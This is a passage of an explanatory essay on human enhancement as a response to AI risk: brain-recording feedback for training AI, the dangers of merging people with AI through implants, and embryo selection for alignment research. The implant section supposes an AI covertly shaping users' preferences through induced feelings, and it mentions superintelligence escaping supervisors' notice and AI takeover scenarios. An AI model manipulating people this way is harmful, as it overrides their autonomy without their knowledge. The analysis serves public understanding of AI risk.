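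*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with data from 21 people, used these signals to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube. The robot learned faster when the signals adjusted its estimates of how good each action was, but adding them to its reward, as Kim had done, made almost no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers corrupted the signals, which is good evidence that the recordings were responsible. But the signals did not help if the researchers introduced them after the robot was already succeeding in more than about a fifth of its attempts.

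Another problem is how the researchers trained the software. They scored the robot's actions against those of programs that already did the task well, and trained the software to predict these scores from brain activity. They admit that the scores may not match what the participants thought. For a new task that no program does well, they would have to get the correct answers some other way, most obviously by asking people.

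In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 130 computer-generated images each and had them press a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best software predicted their answers correctly 81% of the time from scalp recordings made just before the press. If it predicted that someone was unsatisfied, the system rewrote the instructions for the image and generated a new one.

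If both answers are equally common and mistakes are equally common in both directions, 81% accuracy gives about 0.3 bits, compared with one bit for the button press itself. The researchers had in mind people who can't press a button or speak, for whom 0.3 bits is much better than nothing. The recording is less reliable than the direct answer anyone else could give.

Only one of these experiments dealt with moral judgement, and it failed. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used brain scans of people judging whether actions were wrong to train four small language models, usually along with written moral questions. Adding the scans did not consistently improve the models' answers. One model averaged 81% with them and 79% without, while another fell from 64% to 53%, and results varied widely from run to run. The training also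 did not make the models' internal activity significantly more like the scans. The models were old and the dataset was small, so better data might produce a different result.

Brain data has done more for language skills. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models that became better at language after researchers trained them to match brain activity more closely. This is encouraging for the general method, but a model that understands sentences better may be no more inclined to do what people want. Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear demonstration that brain data improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

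### Momentary reactions and considered values

Larger studies would solve some of these problems. The experiments with robots and images had between 10 and 25 participants each, and those in the Tufts and image studies were mostly in their late teens or twenties. If three people had the same opinion of an image, and the software read each of them correctly 81% of the time with independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for tens or hundreds of hours each, perhaps while they play games that involve cooperation and deceit. That would reduce the noise but also tie the AI closely to the values of those few people.

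More data would not help if the signal measures the wrong thing. Error potentials occur when a robot does something unexpected, but an unexpected action can be good. An AI much more capable than its supervisors would often surprise them by being right. It could also do something harmful that they failed to understand, and their brains would show no alarm because they hadn't noticed a problem. Brain recordings therefore share the main weakness of ordinary ratings, which is that they depend on the person's understanding.

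People's first reactions also differ from what they think after reflection. Someone may laugh at a cruel joke and then regret it, or feel disgust at an operation they want the surgeon to perform. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate each image twice and excluded the trials in which the two answers differed, because an undecided person doesn't produce a clear signal. That is sensible for studying pictures, but on moral questions, developers often most need guidance on the cases where people hesitate. The best way to get it is to let people think, argue and change their minds.

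Recordings could still be useful as a check on ratings. If a recording showed that someone was troubled by an answer they approved, or wasn't paying attention when they rated it, the developer could ask them to look again. To find out whether recordings are worth the cost, researchers would have to train one AI with them and another with the same money spent on extra raters or more time for the existing ones, then see which AI behaved more as people want on reflection. Santaniello and colleagues list a comparison with other kinds of human feedback as future work.

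## What merging could cost the people who merge

Someone who merged with an AI would have a permanent two-way link to a system that other people probably owned, and couldn't stop at will as a volunteer in a brain-recording study can. The owners, or the AI itself, might use the link to change what the person wanted, and a government might use it to stay in power. Even if no one misused the link, the person might change so much that they no longer existed in any sense they cared about.

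### Manipulation through an implant

Musk wants implants to write to the brain as well as read from it. Kahn, Vanian and Khan (2022) warned in *Elon Musk claims Neuralink's brain implants will 'save' memories like photos* that superintelligent machines could use such a two-way link to control people as easily as people could use it to keep up with the machines.

People have some defences against ordinary persuasion. They see or hear an advertisement or a chatbot's argument, so they know it came from outside and can doubt it, look away or ask a friend. But if an implant made someone feel calm or eager, the feeling would seem to be their own. Through the implant, an AI could make its user slightly happier when considering one option and slightly uneasy when considering another. The user would develop a preference and, if asked, would probably give sincere reasons for it.

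Nobody could do this reliably with today's implants. Arbaugh's and Harrell's implants only read brain activity. Deep brain stimulators do alter it, and doctors have used a more advanced kind to treat a woman whose severe depression had resisted other treatments. They found a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and set the implant to interrupt it whenever it appeared. That device responds to a mood, which is much easier to detect than an opinion. Kahn and colleagues noted in 2022 that scientists still could not interpret the brain activity behind complex, conceptual thoughts.

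But a manipulator might not need to read people's opinions to change them. Smart glasses can record what their wearer is looking at. If an implant produced a pleasant feeling whenever a particular politician or product came into view, even fairly crude stimulation might change how the wearer felt about that politician or product. So implants could become dangerous well before they can write facts or ideas into the brain.

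Altman may want such a link only to read from his brain, not write to it. In August 2025 he told journalists that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and added, "Maybe I want read-only." *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* (Abdullahi, 2025) also quotes him as saying that he would "definitely not sew something to" his brain.

An interface that only reads the brain is less dangerous because the AI would still have to use a screen or speaker to persuade its user, who could notice the attempt and argue back. But it would give the AI better information. Musk told Axios in 2018 that AI could produce "incredibly effective" propaganda by watching feedback online and improving a message within milliseconds. That feedback is now mostly what people click, write and share. A brain interface might also reveal which messages tempted someone who then scrolled past, so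 the AI could learn from its failures too. According to Futurism's *Brain Hacking*, a group of 27 neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and AI engineers warned in *Nature* that interfaces could give companies, hackers and governments "new ways to exploit and manipulate people".

A read-only device therefore removes the worst of the danger, but it only gives the user a faster way to enter information into a computer. Most of the merging would be lost, because Musk's AI layer would have to write to the brain.

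Defenders of two-way links could limit them by using a stimulator that can produce only a few approved patterns, with a switch that physically disconnects it. These limits would protect well against a greedy company or an ordinary hacker, but poorly against a superintelligence that had helped to design the device. However, a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to manipulate people without any implant, so implants add most to the power of weaker AI systems and of human owners who could not otherwise get their way.

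### Who would control the link

In his 2018 interview, Musk compared humanity's possible future to the current situation of gorillas and chimpanzees, which live in small corners of the Earth because humans became much more intelligent than them. He meant merging to prevent this, and also to stop governments and large corporations from monopolising AI.

Implants would spread access to AI, but the AI would presumably still run in a data centre, whose owner could raise the price, change the software or cut someone off. People who had thought with an AI for years might find it much harder to go without it than chatbot users do, so they would have a strong reason to accept whatever terms the owner set. Musk's argument would work better if people ran the AI on their own computers, with software that anyone could inspect, but that would break the monopoly whether they used implants or keyboards.

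In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), the philosophers Turner and Schneider worry that only the rich could afford enhancement, which would open an intellectual gap between them and everyone else. The usual reply is that new technology gets cheaper. The share of American households with a mobile phone rose from 10% in 1994 to 63% in 2004. Implants might follow the same path, although surgery is harder to make cheap than electronics. Even a ten-year delay could be too long if the first people to merge used their advantage to take lasting control.

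If implants did become cheap, people might have little choice about getting one. Bloomberg Law's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Turner and Schneider imagine schools, employers or governments requiring it, but competition could have the same effect without a rule. Suppose two people want a job that is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and an implant costs its user 2 in medical risk and lost privacy. If both or neither have implants, each has an even chance. If only one does, that person has a 90% chance. The table gives what each can expect, after subtracting the cost of the implant:

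| | Rival has no implant | Rival has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| No implant | 5 | 1 |
| Implant | 7 | 3 |

Each of them does better with an implant, whatever the other does. So both get one, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 5. They would gain overall only if implants raised the value of the job above 14. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, have always said that enhancement should be optional. The law would still let these two refuse, but whoever refused alone would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the job.

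### Permanent dictatorship

Jack Rafferty (2021), co-founder of LEEP, believes that brain interfaces could make a totalitarian state last forever. Internal opposition is one of a dictatorship's main weaknesses, and it is hard to detect because careful opponents, including some in the ruling party, hide what they think. An interface that reads thoughts could expose them. One that also writes to the brain could cause pain in response to a disloyal thought, or make people unable to feel anger at the state.

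Earlier writers had assumed that a permanent dictatorship would have to cover the whole world, because its citizens would otherwise see that people elsewhere were freer and richer. Rafferty replies that interfaces could suppress the desire for that freedom and wealth, while nuclear weapons deter invasion, so a single country could remain totalitarian indefinitely. Democracies would still occasionally collapse, but dictatorships would no longer turn back into democracies. If a quarter of democracies fell each century and a quarter of dictatorships became free, the world would settle at an even split. If the dictatorships never became free, fewer than a quarter of the original democracies would be left after 500 years.

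He put the risk over the next century at about 1%. This combines a 70% chance that powerful interfaces become popular, a 30% chance that some governments then use them to control much of their population, a 5% chance that totalitarianism spreads worldwide, a 90% chance that it reaches everyone, and a 90% chance that it lasts. Less cautious guesses gave 5.4%. Little evidence supports any of these numbers. But the first two imply a 21% chance that at least one government will control its people in this way, which would be terrible even if no other country followed.

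The current technology gives a dictator much less than this. Decoders like Arbaugh's need a cooperative user to learn from, and a dissident could refuse or think about something else. Surgery is another obstacle, since implanting a fifth of a country of 50 million people within ten years would take about 2,700 operations a day. A dictator might find it easier to have AI monitor everyone's messages and movements. But stimulation that causes pain needs no cooperation, and a device that worked from outside the skull would remove the need for surgery.

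Rafferty's argument is a particular problem for anyone who recommends merging as protection from AI. For merging to protect humanity, most people would need an interface that can read from and write to their brains. A government that wanted to control its citizens' minds would need the same thing, and the safety programme's backers would already have paid for it and persuaded people to accept it.

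### Laws on brain data

Some governments have begun to protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the recordings it had collected from a former senator's headset. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Californians can now tell a company to delete such data or limit its use.

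These laws mostly deal with reading. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing writing. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. According to its preamble, machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier.

Susan Schneider, in *AI and the Future of the Mind*, warned that without legislation, companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder and dictators would have "the ultimate mind control device". Existing laws offer some protection against companies but very little against dictators, who can repeal or ignore them. Consent is also a weak safeguard if people need an implant to keep their jobs, because they will agree to almost any terms.

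Some supporters of neurotechnology want funders to pay for the most beneficial or risk-reducing devices before anyone builds the rest, an approach they call differential neurotechnology development. They estimate that about $4 billion a year goes into non-drug technology for the brain and nervous system, and that hardly any of it serves this purpose. Sensors that cannot stimulate the brain are a sensible candidate for early funding, because researchers could use them to study human values without giving an AI a way to change those values.

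Other devices are harder to classify. A reliable lie detector could help countries and companies trust each other. For example, chipmakers could require buyers to promise not to build dangerous AI, and refuse to sell to anyone who failed a test of that promise. But a dictator could use the same device to find hidden opponents.

### Whether the same person would survive

Merging could also go wrong even if no one misuses it. Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells brain enhancements. Its most ambitious product, "Merge", gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is, which philosophers have debated for centuries.

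| What a person is | Whether the customer survives |
|---|---|
| A particular brain and body | No, because computers replace the brain |
| A soul, or something else that is not physical | Only if the soul stays with the new system |
| A continuing set of memories, beliefs and character traits | Perhaps, if these carry over without changing too much |
| Nothing, because the self is an illusion | There was never a self to lose |

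Schneider worries that people could pass the point of no return without noticing. In *The Future of the Mind*, she describes someone who adds a chip to improve their working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps adding more. She told The Next Web, in *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019), that a few chips would do no great harm. But she could not say whether the limit was 15% of the brain or 75%, because any choice seems arbitrary.

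Many supporters of merging think a person is a pattern, like a program that can run on different machines. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, Schneider responds with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still lying in the scanner with his tumour, while the android begins the life he had hoped for. Because both have his pattern but they can't both be him, Schneider concludes that the right pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person.

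The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, part of a paper he first published in 2010, is more hopeful about gradual change. He imagines that surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. After 100 months, nothing biological is left in his brain. The argument that he survives is short:

1. Replacing 1% of the brain with an exact functional equivalent does not turn the man into someone else.
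2. This is true of every replacement, from the first to the hundredth.
3. Therefore the man with the silicon brain is the original man.

Anyone who denies that a man would survive the gradual replacement of his brain has to say that he dies at a particular step or that he dies by degrees. Chalmers finds both options unattractive. If losing a tiny part of the brain could kill a person, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people all the time. He also argues that consciousness would continue throughout, since it would be strange if a man's experience faded while he still sincerely reported that nothing had changed. He is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual replacement, but unsure about a process that destroys the brain and starts a copy.

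Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, doubts that we can learn anything about the last replacement from the first. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive worse head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do the work of the neurons they replace. Weir answers that this helps only if doing the same work keeps someone the same person, which is the point in dispute. He also cites an objection from Schneider and fellow philosopher Joseph Corabi that there might be consciousness at every moment of the process, yet the later experiences might belong to someone new.

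Neither side has a decisive argument, and philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards saying that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy from new matter, while 31% leaned towards saying the person would die. Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose this disagreement, much as many American hospitals require patients to see a counsellor before a genetic test.

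Most of this debate is about replacing the brain, however, whereas Musk proposes adding to it. Even someone who thinks a person is their brain can accept an implant that leaves the brain intact. The risk is that an added layer might change memories and character too much. Chalmers's argument is less reassuring here, because his circuits leave the man's behaviour exactly as it was, while enhancement is meant to change what people can do. Chalmers thinks people could survive that too, if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before. But a merger that had to keep up with rapidly improving AI might not leave time for gradual stages.

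### Tools as part of the mind

Chalmers has also helped develop a more positive view of added technology. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their best-known example, Inga wants to go to a museum and remembers where it is. Otto, whose memory is failing, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as Inga's memory does for her, so it is part of his mind. If they are right, many people have already extended their minds with phones, and an AI implant would extend them further without making them someone else.

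This supports Musk's claim that people already have a crude digital layer. It also makes the implant seem less important, because Otto's notebook is part of his mind even though he reads it with his eyes. It counts as part of his mind because he always has it with him and believes what he has written in it without hesitation.

That trust would be risky with an AI. Someone who secretly changed an address in Otto's notebook would change what he believed, and he would have no reason to check. Unlike the notebook, an AI can rewrite its own contents and may have goals of its own, so the more completely it became part of someone's mind, the less protection they would have against it.

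### What it would mean for humanity to survive

Kurzweil, in a passage that Weir quotes, expects people to keep the biological part of their intelligence for a while, but thinks it will become "of increasingly little consequence". This could happen without anyone losing neurons. Suppose the AI layer starts out equal to the brain and doubles in capacity every year. After 30 years, everyone might still be alive, but their brains would supply only about a billionth of the total thinking capacity, which is the share Musk has predicted for humanity in the distant future.

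Truthdig's 2026 essay *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* describes this kind of future as extinction. On its reading of Altman, people can escape replacement by AI only by becoming digital beings themselves, so *Homo sapiens* disappears either way. The essay also objects that most people would not want to become digital beings, and that the billionaires who owned the technology would probably not offer it to everyone who did.

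The charge fits some of what Altman has said. In 2016 he called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. The charge is less fair to his broader idea, which also included electrodes and friendship with a chatbot, because people with electrodes in their brains are still human. But the essay is right that a plan to save humanity by merging does nothing for those who refuse, unless the people who merge decide to protect them.

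Transhumanists answer that survival has never required staying the same. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules change constantly, but the pattern can last for years. Bostrom went further in 2005, writing that preserving personal identity "is not everything", because people can value things other than themselves, or be content if only parts of them survive and flourish. On that view, a future of digital minds that kept human memories, humour and affection might be a success, even if nobody alive today lived to see it.

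Weir doubts that many people would find this attractive. Transhumanists usually promise readers that they themselves will live longer and better lives. Weir says he would rather live on through his children and his philosophy articles than leave behind digital replicas that were not him. He adds that people who do care about passing on their memories and character should want to change them as little as possible. That is a reason to prefer modest enhancements, some of which need no connection to an AI.

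## Making people smarter without connecting them to AI

People made smarter without implants might protect humanity from AI even if they couldn't keep up with it. They might work out how to align a superintelligence, or write treaties that stop anyone from building a dangerous one. This would take less enhancement than merging, because researchers would have to solve alignment only once, while someone who supervises an AI has to keep improving for as long as the AI does.

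### Stopping AI to buy time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known supporters of this idea. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone on Earth will die if a superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. They want the world to stop racing to build one and use the time to find a safe way forward, and they currently think enhancing human intelligence is the most promising way. They do not expect enhanced people to compete with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the book's companion website, calls the attempt to keep pace "doomed" because an AI could do whatever an implant user does, but ten thousand times faster.

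*Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. Alchemists had the same trouble with recipes for gold. Chemistry still advanced because people survived their failed experiments and could try again. A failed superintelligence might kill everyone, so its designers would have to be right the first time. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. It suggests that researchers enhanced to a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and expect an idea to work only when it would.

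Yudkowsky and Soares prefer making people smarter to asking an AI to solve the alignment problem. They argue that an AI able to solve it would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. They add that people already share basic human motives, however intelligent they are.

Nobody has met anyone a step smarter than Einstein, so the claim about such people's judgement is a guess. Einstein is mixed evidence for it, since he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that failed. Greater intelligence might improve people's ideas more than their judgement of those ideas.

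The plan depends on stopping AI first, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves insist. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Even if a medical breakthrough enhanced people quickly, those people would need years or decades to solve alignment, and they would not have that long in an arms race.

A simple inequality shows the difficulty. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs A years of research and superintelligence needs C years, and that enhanced people speed up the two kinds of research by factors of a and c. Alignment comes first only if

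A / a < C / c

McAleese (2022) guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that alignment would take about 50 years. If superintelligence were ten years away, enhanced people would have to speed up alignment more than five times as much as AI development, starting immediately. If they sped up both equally, superintelligence would still come first, and it would arrive sooner than it would have without them. An effective ban on developing superintelligence would delay it for as long as the ban lasted, so even a modest improvement in alignment research could be enough.

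Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a team of researchers who are chosen for their visible altruism, enhanced slowly and given a well-designed institution to work in. They accept that others may reasonably fear a power grab. According to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, enhanced people who failed to solve alignment might still help by designing better treaties and laws, or by advancing medicine so quickly that there was less reason to rush towards AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend exploring other options, and ask people who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway.

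### Choosing between embryos

Live Science (2026) names four companies that already offer embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Couples who have IVF often produce several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents can then choose the embryo with the best score.

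Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise intelligence. Their model amounts to:

gain in IQ points = k × 7.5

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports, from a simulation of ten million couples, that choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 11.5 points over choosing one at random. The gain is k times 7.5 points, a cautious figure for the standard deviation among one couple's embryos. Here k is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos, k is 1.54.

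That assumes the score captures all the relevant genetic differences. For a real score, the formula becomes:

gain = k × 15 × r / √2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the whole population, and the √2 appears because the genetic variance among siblings is half that among strangers. r measures how strongly the score predicts intelligence within a family. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to an r of 0.71.

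Scores are still well short of that, but they have improved. With the best score of 2016, choosing from ten embryos would have gained about three points, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. In April 2026, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reported an r of about 0.45, based on 5,378 pairs of siblings. The table applies the formula to both cases:

| Embryos | k | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with the 2026 score |
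|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.5 |

Even these figures may be too high. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written before the new score, estimated that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about six IQ points, and considered ten healthy embryos optimistic for most couples. It also noted that when one person takes two IQ tests a month apart, the results differ by eight points on average.

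The two estimates are closer than they look. The siblings took short tests, which measure ability imprecisely, and the figure of 0.45 includes a correction for this. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports an uncorrected r of 0.355 in the larger group, which gives a gain of 5.8 points. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not the result of one short test. But the company that sells the new score has not published the full method for calculating it, so outsiders can't verify its accuracy.

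Seven points would hardly change one child's chances of solving alignment. But if everyone gained 7.3 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 170. That would require almost every couple to use IVF. Some supporters of enhancement want far larger gains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. That is 105 IQ points above the mean, or 14 times the gain from one round of selection from ten embryos.

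Then the children have to grow up. A couple who started treatment now might have a baby in late 2027, and that child would turn 25 in 2052. Even the cautious experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as their median date for AI that outperforms most professionals.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more powerful method, iterated embryo selection. Scientists would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would repeat this until large genetic changes had built up. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary generations. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, and thought that using eggs and sperm made from stem cells could greatly increase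 its effects. But the children would be less closely related to their parents, and inbreeding could bring out harmful genes unless the programme started with many donors. Children born after the last round would also need another 25 years to become researchers.

### Gene editing, organoids and emulation

Gene editing could produce combinations of genes that none of a couple's embryos happens to have. But thousands of variants affect intelligence, each very slightly, so an editor would have to make many changes without damaging anything else. The editor would also need to know which variants cause the effect. Embryo selection can use a variant that merely lies close to the causal one, because an embryo usually inherits both, but editing the wrong one would achieve nothing. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo selection and so has an interest in playing down editing, said that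 editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away", as SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reported.

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *If Anyone Builds It* lists a 2023 analysis arguing that this might work. *We have to Upgrade* is more doubtful, because many of the genes behind differences in ability act while the brain is first developing, so changing them at 30 might do little.

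Another proposal is to add brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to people's brains. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compared adding organoids, adding a computer through an interface, and doing both. Kitamura assumes that only living brain tissue can do the thinking behind genuine consent. If a person added only a computer, their capacity to consent would still depend on their original brain, however powerful the computer was. Organoids would increase that capacity, but a large enough one might change who the person was. Kitamura therefore favours doing both, because the computer can do some of the extra work and the organoid can be smaller.

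These conclusions follow almost entirely from the assumptions. Kitamura assumes that organoids can grow without limit and work properly with the rest of the brain, and reports no experiments. The combination also only postpones the problem. If the organoid supplies half of the extra capacity a person needs to match an AI, it has to double in size whenever that need doubles, so the risk to the person's identity keeps growing. The version without a computer would be a real alternative to merging, but in Kitamura's model it carries the greatest risk to identity.

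Whole-brain emulation would do the most to overcome the slowness of biology. A copy of an alignment researcher that ran a hundred times faster than the original could do ten years' work in about five weeks. *Biological superintelligence* argues that emulations and other minds modelled closely on the human brain would avoid the alignment problem entirely, provided they arrived before human-level AI.

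That is too optimistic. A copy of a selfish person would be selfish, and changes meant to make an emulation more intelligent could also change what it wanted. Even a well-meaning person might behave differently after gaining the ability to think a hundred times faster and make copies of themselves. Emulation is also a route to advanced AI, as *We have to Upgrade* notes, so research on it might help AI companies.

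Brain emulation is also unlikely to arrive before human-level AI. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* thought most people in the field expected human-level AI to come first. Traders on the prediction market Manifold have put the chance of brain emulation by 2039 at 48%, but such markets are a weak guide to distant events because traders prefer bets that pay out soon.

### Whether safety would gain more than AI development

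Enhanced people might go to work for AI companies. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, listed human enhancement as one way to reduce the risk, but warned that enhanced people might build unsafe AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of enhancement, accepts that many enhanced people would work on making AI more powerful.

The essay's main reply, which McAleese also makes, is that alignment depends more on foresight than AI development does. AI developers can try many designs and keep whatever works. If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, there may be no second attempt, so researchers have to understand the problem in advance. More intelligence should therefore speed up alignment more than AI development, making a larger than c in the inequality.

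This is plausible, but it depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. If they can learn from mistakes in today's models how to align future ones, trial and error helps alignment too, and the advantage shrinks. McAleese suggests making trial and error more useful for alignment by turning safety problems into concrete tests and dividing them into parts. Many moderately talented researchers might then match a few exceptional ones, without waiting for a more intelligent generation.

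*HIA and X-risk part 1* also argues that more intelligent AI developers would be more likely to recognise the danger and stop. If nearly all the most able people warned against superintelligence, others would find it harder to keep building it. According to the essay, very intelligent people can still deceive themselves, but this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. However, able researchers already disagree about how dangerous AI is, so intelligence alone may not lead them to agree.

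The essay's shortest argument is a "reversal test". Its premises are that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one. The conclusion is that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. But someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast could reject the first premise, since less able developers would make slower progress.

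The essay also makes a weaker economic argument, that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if millions of geniuses were curing diseases. But companies also build AI because it could be cheaper than human experts and work without sleep, and having more brilliant people would not remove those reasons.

Restricting enhancement to safety researchers would help them without helping AI companies. This could work for adults, at least until they changed jobs, but nobody can ensure that a child selected as an embryo in 2027 won't join an AI company in 2052. A small enhanced group would also be well placed to seize power, a danger Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. *HIA and X-risk part 1* favors wide access, so that the majority can restrain anyone who misuses greater intelligence. Wide access would be much safer under an enforced ban on superintelligence, because AI companies could not use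 their enhanced staff to build it.

### Wisdom and unequal benefits

Some critics say humanity lacks wisdom more than intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 1* replies that judgement is difficult mental work, and that good values depend on understanding. This reply is convincing about foreseeing consequences but less so about caring about them. A more intelligent person might see clearly that a project endangered strangers and still go ahead for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by choosing people who have already shown altruism, which parents can't do with an embryo.

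The benefits would also be unequal. According to Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. The new intelligence score transfers better, but *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found that it kept only 66% of its effect in African Americans. If that holds within their families, choosing from ten embryos would gain them 4.8 points instead of 7.3. Rich parents could also pay for more rounds of IVF to get more embryos to choose from.

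Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* links Yudkowsky and Soares's outlook to eugenics, the old movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They reply that the ethical problems of enhancement have to be weighed against letting superintelligence kill everyone. But the risk of extinction can justify accepting those problems only if enhancement would substantially reduce that risk, which depends mostly on whether enhancement could arrive in time.

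### How much a delay is worth

*FAQ*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, says a very common objection is that too little time remains before advanced AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* replies that there is a substantial chance of having enough time, and that implants or signalling molecules might in theory work faster than genetics. But neither implants nor signalling molecules have yet made a healthy adult significantly more intelligent.

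If governments did stop AI development, people would face other dangers while they waited. McAleese distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up for as long as humanity remains exposed to them. Step risks come from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence or of an engineered virus. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from both, so delaying it could leave them exposed for longer.

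McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe such as extinction, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. State risks add about 0.003% a year. Other new technologies add more, a combined risk of about 8% this century, or 0.08% a year if spread evenly. On those figures, a 50-year delay would remove nearly all the risk from AI and add about 4% from everything else. McAleese stresses that the numbers are very uncertain, and that speeding AI up could be safer if the other technologies turned out to be more dangerous than estimated.

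Enhancement could shorten the delay. *New cause area* estimates that ending it after 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the total risk by about a percentage point. By McAleese's figures, ten fewer years of exposure to other new technologies would avoid a similar risk, about 0.8%.

The benefit could be larger if the ban on superintelligence might fail. If the ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36.4% chance of lasting 50 years and a 44.6% chance of lasting 40. Needing it for ten fewer years therefore raises the chance that it lasts long enough by about eight percentage points. If the chance of collapse is 10% a year, the ban will almost certainly fail before either date, and the gain is only about one point. Enhancement through embryos therefore helps most when a ban is fairly stable but not permanent. McAleese considers enhancement a further reason to delay superintelligence,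 but thinks the first enhanced researchers would probably come too late if AI advanced quickly.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, wants to enhance people without stopping AI. In early 2024 he argued that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. He expected everyone to eventually direct the equivalent of a large company of AI workers, and thought people would need other technological breakthroughs to keep a grasp on such a world. His main candidate was a closer fusion of people and machines. He put most of his hope in wearable devices, such as headsets and earphones that detect brain activity. He gave bioengineering a smaller role because it raises greater safety and ethical problems.

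Ball's approach could start much sooner than one that relies on a new generation of children, and it doesn't need a worldwide ban. But he admitted that nobody knows whether such devices would let people keep pace with AI. He also feared that people who refused the devices would lose out to those who accepted them, and thought governments would probably have to protect those who refused. Bostrom's point that understanding is the slow step applies to headsets as much as to implants.

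## Truth-seeking AI and a balance among rival systems

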